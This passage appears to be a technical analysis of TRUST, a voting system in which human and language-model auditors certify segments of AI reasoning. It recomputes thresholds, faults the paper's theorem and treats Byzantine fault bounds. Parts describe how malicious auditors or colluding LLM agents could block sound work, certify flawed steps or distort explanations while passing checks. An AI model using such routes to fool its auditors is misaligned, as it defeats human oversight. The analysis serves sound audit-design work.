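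Larger bodies of evidence point to a lower but still substantial error rate. PRM800K is a widely used collection of human judgements on the individual steps of AI-written maths solutions, and Gupta and Joshi report that errors affect about 20% of its labels. Judging these steps is probably the closest match to the work of a human auditor in TRUST. The errors also mean that researchers who use such labels to measure how well a model audits will sometimes mark the model wrong when it is right.

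Specialists checking harder material disagree fairly often. In *GTBench* (2026), two experts who graded AI-written proofs in graph theory had a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 on one set of answers and 0.52 on another. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and researchers usually call values like these moderate. A language model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.64. But on a topic where several models had invented or misstated a theorem, the experts identified the false theorem, while the language model attributed the failure to a wrong method.

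Agreement can be higher for student proofs. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), two groups of human graders gave the same mark in 87% of cases on one part of the marking scheme and 95% on the other. Disagreements often arose because one group had missed an error. A language model also spotted most of the errors, but it deducted more marks for them and penalised students for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. Student proofs are easier for people to check than fluent AI-written ones, so these figures are probably close to the best agreement one can expect.

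### When experts disagree about the standard

Missed errors explain only some disagreements among people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners with Thai Bar Council training marked the same 15 essay answers. Each had the question, the official marking rules and a model answer that all three had agreed on in advance. They gave one answer scores of 1, 7 and 8 out of 10.

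All three examiners agreed that the candidate had reached the right conclusion about a company's liability but had relied on a general section of the commercial code without citing the exception that decided the case. The marking rules give 0 to 1 for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but do not specify which applies when a decisive citation is missing. The first examiner considered the omission fatal, while the others did not. On two further answers with the same omission, the first examiner gave 1 and 2 and the others gave between 6 and 7.

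The same examiners agreed well where the rules were clear. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two questions, and all three examiners gave one of those answers a 9 and another an 8. Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36, though with so few answers the true value could plausibly be anywhere from just below 0 to 0.71.

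The error rate of honest auditors can only be measured against a correct verdict, and the disputed answers have none until someone amends the marking rules. If half marks count as a pass, the panel would certify the first answer by two votes to one, just over the threshold of 0.66, and TRUST would record the strict examiner as mistaken. TRUST's human panels would often meet such cases, because ambiguous legal segments go to the more expensive auditors. A clearer rule about missing citations would remove the disagreement, which would persist even if examiners were trained to be more careful.

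## Vote thresholds when auditors err independently

When auditors err independently, a panel's reliability depends on how many auditors vote, how many votes a segment needs to pass and how often each auditor is right. Huang and colleagues derive TRUST's statistical guarantees from these numbers. The mathematics is that of biased coin tosses, and its best-known result is Condorcet's theorem.

### Condorcet's theorem

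Suppose that n auditors judge a segment and each is right with probability p. The chance that k particular auditors are right and the other n − k are wrong is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to choose those k auditors, so the chance that exactly k are right is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If n auditors err independently and each is right with the same probability, the number who are right, k, follows a binomial distribution. Adding up the probabilities for every k above n/2 gives the chance that a majority is right. If three auditors are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. With five such auditors, the majority is right in 83.7% of cases, and with 21, in 97.4%.

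Condorcet's theorem applies when p is above one half and the same for every auditor. The majority verdict of an odd-sized panel then becomes more reliable as the panel grows, and its reliability approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sketches a proof that reliability approaches this limit. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a large panel is likely to be close to p, so if p is above one half, the correct votes are almost certain to be a majority. The same reasoning shows that if p is below one half, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

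Huang and colleagues prove a version of this result for TRUST. If no auditor is malicious, the chance that a majority is wrong is at most exp(−2n(0.5 − ε)²), where n is the number of auditors and ε is each honest auditor's error rate. For human auditors with an error rate of 0.30, the bound is 57% with 7 auditors and 19% with 21. These bounds are correct but loose, since the binomial formula gives 12.6% and 2.6%. They also apply only to majority voting, whereas TRUST requires 66% of the votes.

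An auditor that is right more than half the time overall may still be unsuitable for a majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more demanding version of the theorem, in which each judge must be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Claude Opus 4.8 would not meet this condition, because in the experiment by Kong and colleagues it accepted 62.1% of flawed proofs. It also accepted 96.4% of sound ones, so it would be right 67% of the time on an even mix of sound and flawed proofs. On the same mix, a majority vote of five independent auditors with those rates would pass 72% of the flawed proofs and be right only 64% of the time. A very large panel would pass almost everything, and its accuracy would fall to 50%.

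### Moving the threshold

The table shows how the vote threshold affects false passes and false rejections on panels of five honest auditors. It uses TRUST's assumed error rates of 0.30 for people and 0.05 for language models, and applies each rate to both sound and flawed segments.

| Passes needed | People: sound rejected | People: flawed passed | Models: sound rejected | Models: flawed passed |
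|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor alone | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 (two-thirds) | 47.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 83.2% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 0.00003% |

With human auditors, raising the threshold from a majority to two-thirds cuts false passes to a fifth of their previous rate but nearly triples false rejections. A panel of five then rejects more sound segments than one person would. This is partly due to rounding, because 66% of five votes is 3.3 and the quorum has to be 4, an effective threshold of 80%. A high threshold causes far fewer false rejections when auditors are accurate. If language models really did err only 5% of the time, a two-thirds vote would almost eliminate false passes and reject only one sound segment in 44.

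Tests on real proofs show the same trade-off, but with much smaller gains from extra votes. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, had gpt-oss-120b judge each solution many times and rejected it if the share of "reject" votes reached a threshold. They set the threshold to reject at most a given share of valid solutions. With that limit at 5%, voting caught 38.4% of invalid solutions to competition problems and 35.9% of those to research-level problems. Relaxing the limit to 10% raised these figures to 45.5% and 48.8%. More votes helped at first, but the gains levelled off.

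They levelled off because extra votes only measure more precisely how often the model rejects a particular solution. If it usually approves a flawed proof, a thousand votes will confirm the approval. Nie and colleagues got much better results by changing the auditor's task. One part of their system proposes specific errors, and another checks whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. With the limit still at 5%, this caught 70.4% of the invalid competition solutions. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so reducing both requires better auditing.

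Requiring unanimous approval can still be the right choice when auditors often miss errors but rarely invent them. Suppose each check of a flawed proof has a 20% chance of finding the error. A majority of seven independent checks would reject the proof only 3% of the time, while a rule that rejects on any objection would do so 79% of the time. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule on 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad problems in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. A single check by GPT-5-mini rejected 8% of the correct solutions and passed about 34% of the incorrect ones. When the model made up to seven checks, first of the whole proof and then of smaller parts, and any objection led to rejection, it rejected 15% of the correct solutions and passed 18% of the incorrect ones. In a smaller comparison, majority voting made almost no difference.

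Splitting the proof may account for part of this gain. Some of the extra rejections were justified. When Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 20 solutions that GPT-5-mini had rejected against the official grade, 10 contained a critical error that the graders had missed. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were nonsense. Strict rules therefore work better with strong auditors, because weak ones reject too much correct work.

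Seven independent checks with GPT-5-mini's original error rates would have rejected 45% of the correct solutions and passed fewer than one in 1,000 of the incorrect ones. The actual error rates changed far less in both directions. Some of the gap may arise because parts of a proof are easier or harder to judge than the whole, but it is large enough to suggest that the checks were not independent.

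### Recomputing the TRUST panel

TRUST's formula for segments accounts for both malicious auditors and honest mistakes. Huang and colleagues calculate how likely each possible number of malicious seats is among the n seats. For each number, they calculate the chance that enough of the remaining seats vote correctly, then combine the results.

The formula looks complicated, but it simplifies completely. It treats each seat as malicious with probability m, independently of the others. A seat casts a correct vote only if its auditor is honest, which has probability 1 − m, and makes no mistake, which has probability 1 − ε. Each seat is therefore right with probability

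p = (1 − m)(1 − ε)

and the number of correct votes again follows the binomial distribution. Malicious auditors have the same effect here as a higher error rate. This is reasonable for a random draw from a large pool but not for an attacker who can concentrate accomplices on one panel, which is the kind of worst case that Byzantine fault bounds address.

The paper's example is a panel of five people with ε = 0.30 and m = 0.10, so p = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A sound segment needs four passes:

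5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ = 0.291 + 0.099 = 0.391

Huang and colleagues' formula is right, but the result they report for it, 0.847, is wrong. Even with no malicious auditors, the panel would pass only 52.8% of sound segments. The closest plausible figure is 83.7%, for a simple majority of honest auditors, so they may have computed something like that instead.

The panel does better with flawed segments. Each auditor wrongly passes a flawed segment with probability 0.37, so the chance that at least four of the five do so is 5 × 0.37⁴ × 0.63 + 0.37⁵, or about 6.6%.

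If 70% to 85% of segments are sound, as Huang and colleagues estimate, only 3% to 7% of the segments this panel certifies would be flawed, so its approval is some evidence that a segment is sound. But 60% to 79% of the segments it rejects would also be sound, so its rejections are poor evidence of an error.

TRUST has the model rewrite rejected segments, which changes both rates. Suppose the model gets five attempts, a new panel judges each one, and rewriting never changes whether the segment is sound. The chance that at least one version passes is then 92% for a sound segment and 29% for a flawed one. Rewriting thus recovers most of the wrongly rejected work but more than quadruples the false passes. Real feedback should fix some errors, which would make the outcome better than this.

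### When a larger panel helps

Adding people to this panel does not fix the problem. In the table, each member is right with probability 0.63, as in the paper's example.

| Seats | Passes needed at 0.66 | Sound passed at 0.66 | Flawed passed at 0.66 | Sound passed by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 4 | 39% | 6.6% | 73% |
| 9 | 6 | 56% | 7.0% | 79% |
| 21 | 14 | 46% | 0.6% | 89% |
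| 99 | 66 | 26% | Almost 0 | 99.6% |

The rounding described above causes the drop at five seats. The long-run decline occurs because about 63% of the auditors in a large panel will pass a sound segment, which is below the required 66%. As the panel grows, it becomes more and more certain to reject the segment. Condorcet's theorem guarantees that a majority vote improves with panel size, since 0.63 is above one half, but it does not guarantee this for TRUST's higher threshold.

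The general condition is that large panels approve sound segments reliably only if

(1 − m)(1 − ε) > τ

where τ is the vote threshold. With τ = 0.66 and people who err 30% of the time, the malicious share must stay below 5.7%. If 10% of auditors are malicious, the honest error rate must stay below 26.7%. Language models that err only 5% of the time leave much more room, since up to 30.5% of them could be malicious.

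Huang and colleagues state that accuracy improves exponentially with panel size, which they say lets users trade cost against reliability. But with their own human auditors, a larger panel would cost more and reject more sound work. If they lowered the threshold for human panels to a simple majority, larger panels would pass more sound work and reject more flawed work. A five-person panel would still pass 27% of flawed segments, however, and better auditors would help more than larger panels.

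The vote threshold must be below the rate at which an auditor passes sound segments and above the rate at which the auditor passes flawed ones. For TRUST's human auditors, these rates are 63% and 37%, so a threshold of 66% is too high. For Claude Opus 4.8 in the proof-checking test, they were 96.4% and 62.1%, so a simple majority is too low but 66% would just work. A single threshold for every kind of auditor is therefore hard to justify. An operator should measure both rates on the material being audited before choosing a threshold.

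### From segments to a whole trace

Once every segment has a verdict, TRUST combines the verdicts into one for the whole trace. Huang and colleagues weight each segment, add up the weights of those that passed, and compare the sum with the trace threshold, a share β of the total weight.

A trace of 20 equally weighted segments with β = 0.7 needs 14 passes, so it can pass with six failed segments. Suppose one step divides by zero and every later step depends on it. Even if every auditor on the panel for that segment notices the error, the trace still scores 19 out of 20 and passes.

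Requiring approval of only a share of the segments makes sense when they are separate pieces of evidence. If a report gives 20 independent reasons to expect rain, the conclusion may still hold if one of them is wrong. In a deduction, a fault in one step carries into every conclusion that relies on it, so a panel must approve every step that the answer depends on before certifying the deduction.

That rule can reject a long trace even when every segment is sound. If each of 20 sound segments passes with probability 0.99, all 20 pass with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Panels of five language models at TRUST's assumed error rate pass 97.7% of sound segments under the two-thirds rule, so a sound 20-segment trace would pass only 63% of the time. With majority votes, it would pass 98% of the time. Under this whole-trace rule, longer deductions therefore need either better panels or a lower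 vote threshold on each segment.

Human panels lower the pass rate the most. In the integral example, programs check five of the 11 nodes and language models check the other six, so the whole trace would pass 87% of the time. Sending one of those six to the paper's human panel instead would cut that to 35%.

Step-by-step voting can approve a trace that no auditor would endorse. Suppose the same five auditors judge five steps and each objects to a different one. Every step passes by four votes to one, but all five auditors believe the trace contains an error. Theorists of collective judgement call this the doctrinal paradox. The step-by-step verdict is better than the auditors' shared verdict on the whole trace if objections are mostly random mistakes, but much worse if each auditor has noticed something that only that auditor is qualified to see. TRUST gives each segment its own panel, so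 nobody would see this pattern of objections.

TRUST also includes a stricter rule than the share rule. Huang and colleagues require every node on the critical path, the chain from the goal to the final answer, to pass. They also allow no unresolved contradictions and no "invalid root" nodes, which are nodes that fail although everything they rely on has passed. In any graph without loops, the earliest failed node is an invalid root, so the last condition rules out every failed node, on or off the critical path, and makes the share rule redundant. But elsewhere in the paper, a trace passes "if and only if" it reaches the required share. A trace with one failed step out of 20 therefore passes under the share rule but fails under the stricter one.

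The program or model that identifies the critical path can also make mistakes. In the tunnel problem from Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper, the splitter listed a nine-node path that left out the time needed for the first third of the tunnel and the equation for the total time, both of which the answer depends on. Deductions often branch, so a rule that follows a single chain can miss essential steps. A safe rule starts from the answer and includes every step it depends on, directly or indirectly.

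### What the TRUST theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues call TRUST's main theorem the Safety-Profitability Guarantee. Its statistical half covers only the share rule, and it limits the chance that a valid trace misses the required share. It doesn't limit the chance that a flawed trace passes.

Let μ be the expected weight of the passing segments in a valid trace and W the weight needed to pass. Suppose that an operator expects to audit N valid traces and wants a chance of at most α of rejecting even one of them. The theorem promises this if

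μ − W ≥ √(½ × σ² × ln(N/α))

where σ² is the variance of the passing weight. In words, a typical valid trace must score far enough above the pass mark that an unlucky set of votes will rarely pull it below.

The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent quantities falls far below its average. For segments with weights w, the probability that the passing weight falls more than a below its average μ is at most exp(−2a²/Σw²), where Σw² is the sum of the squared weights. Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper states this correctly in a proposition, but its proof of the main theorem uses the variance in place of Σw². The 2026 paper repeats the mistake. The variance is at most a quarter of Σw², and much smaller still when the segments are reliable, so the theorem's bound is far stronger than Hoeffding's inequality can support.

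A trace of two segments disproves the theorem as published. Suppose each segment has a panel of five language models and a 97.7% chance of passing, and β = 0.7. The operator audits 1,440 valid traces a day and accepts a 1% chance of rejecting even one of them that day. This trace meets the published condition, so the theorem implies that a valid trace fails less than once in 100,000 audits. But both segments have to pass, because one out of two is only 50%, which is below β. A valid trace therefore fails 4.5% of the time, and the operator would reject about 64 valid traces a day.

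The corrected condition is

μ − W ≥ √(½ × Σw² × ln(N/α))

In the same setting, the corrected condition requires at least 78 equally weighted segments, whereas the published one requires only two. The corrected condition is safe but very cautious. An exact binomial calculation shows that with only 20 segments, a valid trace would fail about twice in 10 million audits. Huang and colleagues also correctly derive a Chernoff bound, a tighter limit that uses each segment's own chance of passing. Despite the mistake, the share rule remains reliable for valid traces of reasonable length, but operators should not use the published condition to choose their settings.

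The theorem's treatment of malicious auditors needs a similar qualification. According to Huang and colleagues, the guarantee can hold with up to 30% malicious human auditors. If honest people also err 30% of the time, each human auditor is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and a panel of five would pass only 18% of sound segments. A valid trace can still reach the required share because programs and language models judge most of its segments, so the human verdicts have little effect on the result. But if the human panels were there to judge the hardest steps, those steps have no reliable check.

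Huang and colleagues also report that accuracy exceeds 99.99% when β is between 0.55 and 0.75. This cannot be true of traces with only one or two flawed steps, because at β = 0.7 the share rule would pass almost all such 20-step traces even if every panel judged its own segment correctly. The figure can hold only if the flawed traces have failures in a large share of their segments.

If every segment must pass, a flawed trace can pass only when its flawed segment does. Its chance of passing is therefore no higher than that segment's, however many sound segments surround the error. For one attempt before the paper's human panel, this limit is 6.6%.

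### Voting until the evidence is strong enough

A fixed panel casts the same number of votes whether a segment is obviously right or hard to judge. An alternative is to keep collecting votes until they provide enough evidence.

If auditors are equally accurate on sound and flawed segments, the strength of the evidence depends on the lead, which is the number of passes minus the number of failures. Each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds that the segment is sound by p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of each auditor. This factor is 1.7 for TRUST's human auditors, so a vote of four to one multiplies the odds by about 5. For language models that err 5% of the time, the factor is 19 and the same vote multiplies the odds by 6,859. A vote of 12 to 9 is as strong as four to one because the lead is the same, but TRUST would reject the segment because only 57% of the auditors passed it.

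*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that votes in this way. It solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Each language model received the current position and had to give only the next move and the resulting position. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the voting rule as "first-to-ahead-by-K", where an answer wins once it leads by K votes.

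The rule suits long chains of steps because requiring a slightly larger lead makes errors much rarer. If each vote is right 99% of the time and there are only two possible answers, the wrong one wins with probability 1/(1 + 99ᴷ), where K is the required lead in votes. A million-move run would be free of mistakes about 34% of the time with K = 3 and about 99% of the time with K = 4. But the puzzle was well suited to this method, since every prompt included the overall strategy and each move had a clear right answer. Choosing a strategy for a diagnosis is much harder to divide into such steps.

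*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a rule that directly limits false passes. A person checks a language model's claim in rounds and rejects it at the first failed check. Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/b, where b is an upper limit on the chance that the person would pass a false claim in that round. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

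Requiring several passes in a row rejects some sound reasoning, and how much depends on the auditors' error rates. To keep the chance of a false pass below 1%, the score has to reach 100. At TRUST's assumed error rate, language models need two passes in a row, and 90% of sound segments pass. Its human auditors would need five, and only 10% of sound segments would pass. An auditor with the error rates that Kong and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 would need four, and 39% of sound proofs would pass.

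The guarantee holds only if b remains a valid limit in every round, even given that all earlier checks have passed. Running GPT-5.5 four times on the same proof would probably break this condition, because a model that has already missed an error is likely to miss it again.

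## Byzantine fault bounds and what they guarantee

The probability formulas for panels assume that each seat has some chance of going to a malicious auditor. Byzantine fault bounds instead assume that at most f participants are faulty, and give the total number of participants a system needs for the others to succeed whatever those f do. Huang and colleagues rely on such a bound when they state that TRUST's two-thirds threshold gives correct outcomes with up to a third of auditors faulty or malicious. The bound is a sound theorem, but it concerns a different task from judging whether a step of reasoning is valid.

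### Three generals and one traitor

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease reduce the problem to a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent. The generals communicate only by messenger. Each knows who sent a message but has no proof of what anyone else received.

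Three generals cannot meet these requirements if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said to retreat. Either the commander or Lieutenant 2 is the traitor. If it is Lieutenant 2, Lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander and attack. Because Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which of them is the traitor, he must attack whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 2 reports. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make the two loyal lieutenants do different things by sending them opposite orders.

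Lamport and colleagues warned readers to be "very suspicious" of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. A rigorous proof does confirm this conclusion.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three versions, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they share the same three orders and reach the same decision, even if those orders conflict.

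The limit for larger groups follows from the case of three. Suppose some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f of the parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Coping with f traitors therefore takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues give a method that works for every group of that size or larger, although the number of messages grows quickly because the generals have to relay reports of reports. The generals would need the same numbers even if they only had to agree approximately, for example by attacking within ten minutes of each other.

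In a later note, Lamport wrote that the main reason for *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) was to give the problem its new name. The paper's traitorous commander corresponds to an auditor who tells half of the other auditors "pass" and the other half "fail".

### Why two quorums must overlap

In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) derive the same number for computers on the internet. Their system keeps copies of a service, such as a file store, on n computers called replicas. The replicas have to process the same requests in the same order even if f of them are faulty.

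Up to f of the n replicas may be faulty and never answer, so the system must be able to proceed after receiving n − f answers. But the f replicas that haven't answered may be honest but slow, in which case f of the answers received may be false. The honest answers outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

With 3f + 1 replicas, the system acts on a request once 2f + 1 of them have voted for it. Any two groups of that size must share at least

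2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

replicas. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one is honest, and an honest replica never votes for two conflicting orders. Two conflicting decisions therefore cannot both get enough votes. With four replicas and one fault, for example, each decision takes three votes and any two decisions have at least two voters in common. With only three replicas and quorums of two, the one shared voter could be the liar.

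A quorum of 2f + 1 out of 3f + 1 is slightly more than two-thirds. Huang and colleagues cite this research as the basis for their two-thirds threshold.

### How timing and signatures change the bound

The figure of 3f + 1 depends on what participants can prove to one another and on whether they can tell silence from delay.

| Messages | Delays | What f faults require |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | Known limit | At least 3f + 1 participants |
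| Signed | Known limit | No minimum share of honest participants |
| Signed | No known limit | At least 3f + 1 participants |

Lamport and colleagues assume in their basic method that every message arrives and that a general can detect a missing one. If the generals can also sign their orders with unforgeable signatures, Lieutenant 2 can show Lieutenant 1 the commander's signed order to retreat. Both then know that the commander sent conflicting orders and can follow the same default. With signatures, loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

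Castro and Liskov use signatures too but still need 3f + 1 replicas, because a crashed replica can't be distinguished from a slow one over the internet. An attacker who delays messages can stall the service but cannot make honest replicas record conflicting decisions. The service resumes once messages arrive in reasonable time.

### Agreement and truth

A Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol makes honest participants agree on the same value, which may be false. Castro and Liskov point out that a faulty user can write garbage to a shared file. Every honest replica in their system then stores the same garbage, as designed.

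Besides agreement, Lamport and colleagues required that a few traitors should not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they declined to define a bad plan. They proposed a majority vote, and reasoned that a few traitors can change its result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case "neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable for generals with different opinions about tactics, but not for an audit, because a step that divides honest auditors evenly may still contain a plain error, and certifying it would be a false pass.

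In Castro and Liskov's protocol, agreement implies correctness because the replicas are deterministic. Starting from the same state, every honest replica computes the same result. A user who receives f + 1 identical replies knows that at least one came from an honest replica, so the result is right. Auditors' approval doesn't guarantee correctness in the same way. If f + 1 human auditors pass a segment, at least one of them is honest, but at TRUST's assumed error rate an honest human auditor passes a flawed segment 30% of the time.

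*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) separates these guarantees for groups of language models. In its system, each of n agents decides whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. If at least 2f + 1 agents back the leading verdict, agents from that group sign a record of that verdict. When their reasons are similar enough, the record also contains a numerical summary of those reasons, made with a model that gives texts of similar meaning similar numbers. The paper distinguishes four levels of guarantee, none of which implies any of the others.

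In one round of their tests, a verdict had the first three guarantees without the fourth. Two of the ten agents were malicious. The eight honest agents voted five to three that the evidence was insufficient. Both malicious agents voted that it supported the claim, which tied the count at five to five, and the published rules broke ties in favour of "supports". Five votes were also enough for a certificate, because 2f + 1 is 5.

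| Level | Guarantee | In the tied round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest participants record the same outcome | Held |
| 2 | At least 2f + 1 agents signed it, so at least f + 1 honest ones did | Held, with three honest signers |
| 3 | The summary of reasons is close to the reasons of the honest signers | Held |
| 4 | The verdict is the one that most honest agents favoured | Failed |

Xu and Ounis fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote. In their tests, this requirement removed the error and lowered the share of certified rounds by at most two percentage points, but it does not guarantee the fourth level. Suppose four honest agents voted "insufficient", three "supports" and one "refutes". The two malicious agents could then make "supports" win by five votes to four. A verdict is certain to be the honest agents' favourite only if it leads by more than f votes, because it would then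 still be ahead without the f votes that might be malicious.

The third guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because honest agents explain the same verdict in very different ways. Xu and Ounis accept texts within 0.65 radians of a central one, but a tenth of the honest explanations lay more than 0.99 radians from the middle of their group. Xu and Ounis also tested attackers who kept the honest verdict and distorted only the reasons. In the subtler attack, 90% of the distorted explanations fell within the limit.

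Only the fourth level concerns a correct verdict, where "correct" means the verdict the honest agents favoured. Xu and Ounis separately check whether the verdict matches the reference answer in their dataset, which is not available to their system. If most honest agents make the same mistake, a system can provide all four guarantees for a false verdict.

### Counting votes with a trusted tally

TRUST's auditors don't need to reach agreement with one another. Each files one vote with a smart contract, and everyone sees the same vote when it is opened, so an auditor can't equivocate by telling different people different things. The contract also closes voting at a set time, without waiting for auditors who stay silent. Equivocation and unlimited delay were the two reasons for needing 3f + 1 participants, and since the contract removes both, the votes only have to be counted.

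If honest auditors never err, 2f + 1 seats are enough to tolerate f malicious auditors, because the f + 1 honest votes outnumber theirs. A panel of five that decides by simple majority can therefore tolerate two. With TRUST's quorum of four, the panel tolerates only one, since two "fail" votes are enough to block a sound segment. But certifying a flawed segment then takes four malicious auditors instead of three. For any quorum q, it takes n − q + 1 wrong votes to block a sound segment and q to certify a flawed one, so the two numbers always add up to n + 1. Abstaining has the same effect as a "fail" vote, because the threshold is a share of the whole panel's stake.

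The contract is only as reliable as the blockchain it runs on, since an attacker who took over the blockchain could change verdicts without corrupting any auditors. The computers that maintain the blockchain do have to agree with one another over a network, so a limit of about one-third faulty machines is appropriate for them. That limit doesn't directly determine how many auditors may lie about a proof, and an attacker who corrupted a panel could still get a false verdict onto a blockchain that worked perfectly.

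### Malice and honest mistakes share one budget

The contract cannot tell a lie from a mistake, so both use up the same tolerance. Suppose that a panel of n has f malicious members and that e of the honest ones misjudge the segment. A sound segment gets n − f − e passes, so the panel certifies it only if

f + e ≤ n − q

A flawed segment gets f + e passes, so the panel stops it only if

f + e < q

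A panel that must withstand w wrong votes in both situations needs at least 2w + 1 seats. This is the 2f + 1 bound again, except that w also counts honest mistakes.

The table applies both conditions to a panel of nine with a quorum of six. The honest members err independently, at the rates TRUST assumes for language models (0.05) and people (0.30).

| Malicious seats | Models: sound passed | Models: flawed passed | People: sound passed | People: flawed passed |
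|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 73% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 99.4% | 0.002% | 55% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 96% | 0.02% | 33% | 13% |
| 3 | 74% | 0.2% | 12% | 26% |

Huang and colleagues state that a panel of k auditors gives correct results with up to ⌊(1 − τ)k⌋ of them faulty or malicious, which is three on a panel of nine. This is strictly true if "faulty" includes every honest auditor who misjudges the segment, but then honest mistakes also count toward the limit of three. If three auditors are malicious, a sound segment passes only if all six honest ones judge it correctly. Six language models would do so 74% of the time, and six people 12% of the time.

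Language models still perform well with two liars on the panel, but a panel of nine people with two liars would reject two-thirds of the sound segments and pass 13% of the flawed ones. Lowering the quorum to five would pass 65% of the sound segments, but also 35% of the flawed ones. No quorum would make this panel reliable at these error rates, because too few of its votes are correct.

### From the pool to the panel

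In Castro and Liskov's system, every replica votes on every decision, so a limit on faulty replicas in the network also limits the faulty votes. TRUST instead draws a few auditors for each segment from a large pool. Even when well under one-third of the pool is malicious, many panels may have well over one-third malicious auditors.

Suppose that 30% of a large pool is malicious and all stakes are equal. A random panel of five has no malicious auditors 17% of the time, exactly one 36% of the time, and two or more 47% of the time. Because a quorum of four tolerates only one malicious auditor, malicious auditors could block a sound segment almost half the time, even if honest auditors never erred.

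The panel protects better against false passes. On 3.1% of panels, malicious auditors hold four or five seats, enough to certify a flawed segment even if no honest auditor makes a mistake. Over the five attempts that TRUST allows, the chance of drawing at least one such panel is about 14%.

*TRUST* (Huang et al., 2026) states in its summary that the voting system guarantees correctness with 30% adversarial participation, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If five-seat panels were drawn from a pool that was 30% adversarial, a sound trace of 20 segments would reach a trace threshold of 0.7 only about 9% of the time, even if honest auditors never erred.

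The theorem in Huang and colleagues' paper applies the 30% figure only to human auditors. It sets the malicious share of programs and language models to zero, on the grounds that automated systems do not behave adversarially. But anyone who stakes money can register an auditor, and the owner of a language model can submit any vote, regardless of what the model concluded. The assumption is safe only if someone checks that each vote came from the stated program or model.

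Larger panels reduce the role of chance. The next table shows roughly how many seats a panel would need to reject fewer than 1% of sound segments when 30% of the pool is malicious.

| Honest error rate | Seats at a threshold of 0.66 | Seats with a simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 31 |
| 0.05 | 48,000 | 50 |
| 0.30 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A threshold of 0.66 requires such large panels because it leaves little margin. If honest auditors never err, up to 34% of a panel can be malicious, only four percentage points above the malicious share of the pool. The malicious share typically varies by about 20 points either way on a panel of five. On a panel of 700 it varies by about 1.7 points, so it exceeds the limit about once in 100 draws.

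When honest auditors err 5% of the time, only 66.5% of the pool votes correctly, half a percentage point above the threshold. When they err 30% of the time, fewer than half of all votes are correct, so adding seats makes a correct result less likely. A panel of 700 would cost $700 to $7,000 per segment at TRUST's price of $1 to $10 for a human check, and it would still require people who never make mistakes.

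A majority rule would thus support the 30% claim with panels of 31 to 50 seats, if honest auditors are accurate. But with a quorum of four, the five-seat panel in Huang and colleagues' example keeps wrongful rejections below 1% only if no more than about 3% of the pool is malicious, even if honest auditors make no mistakes.

These calculations all assume that attackers corrupt auditors before the draw. TRUST's contract receives the panel members' addresses before they vote. An attacker who could read those addresses and reach their owners would need to bribe only two people to block a segment or four to certify one, however large and honest the rest of the pool was.

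### Experiments with faulty language-model agents

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that networks of seven language-model agents reached the right answer with six of them faulty, a fault rate of 85.7%, which is far above the one-third bound.

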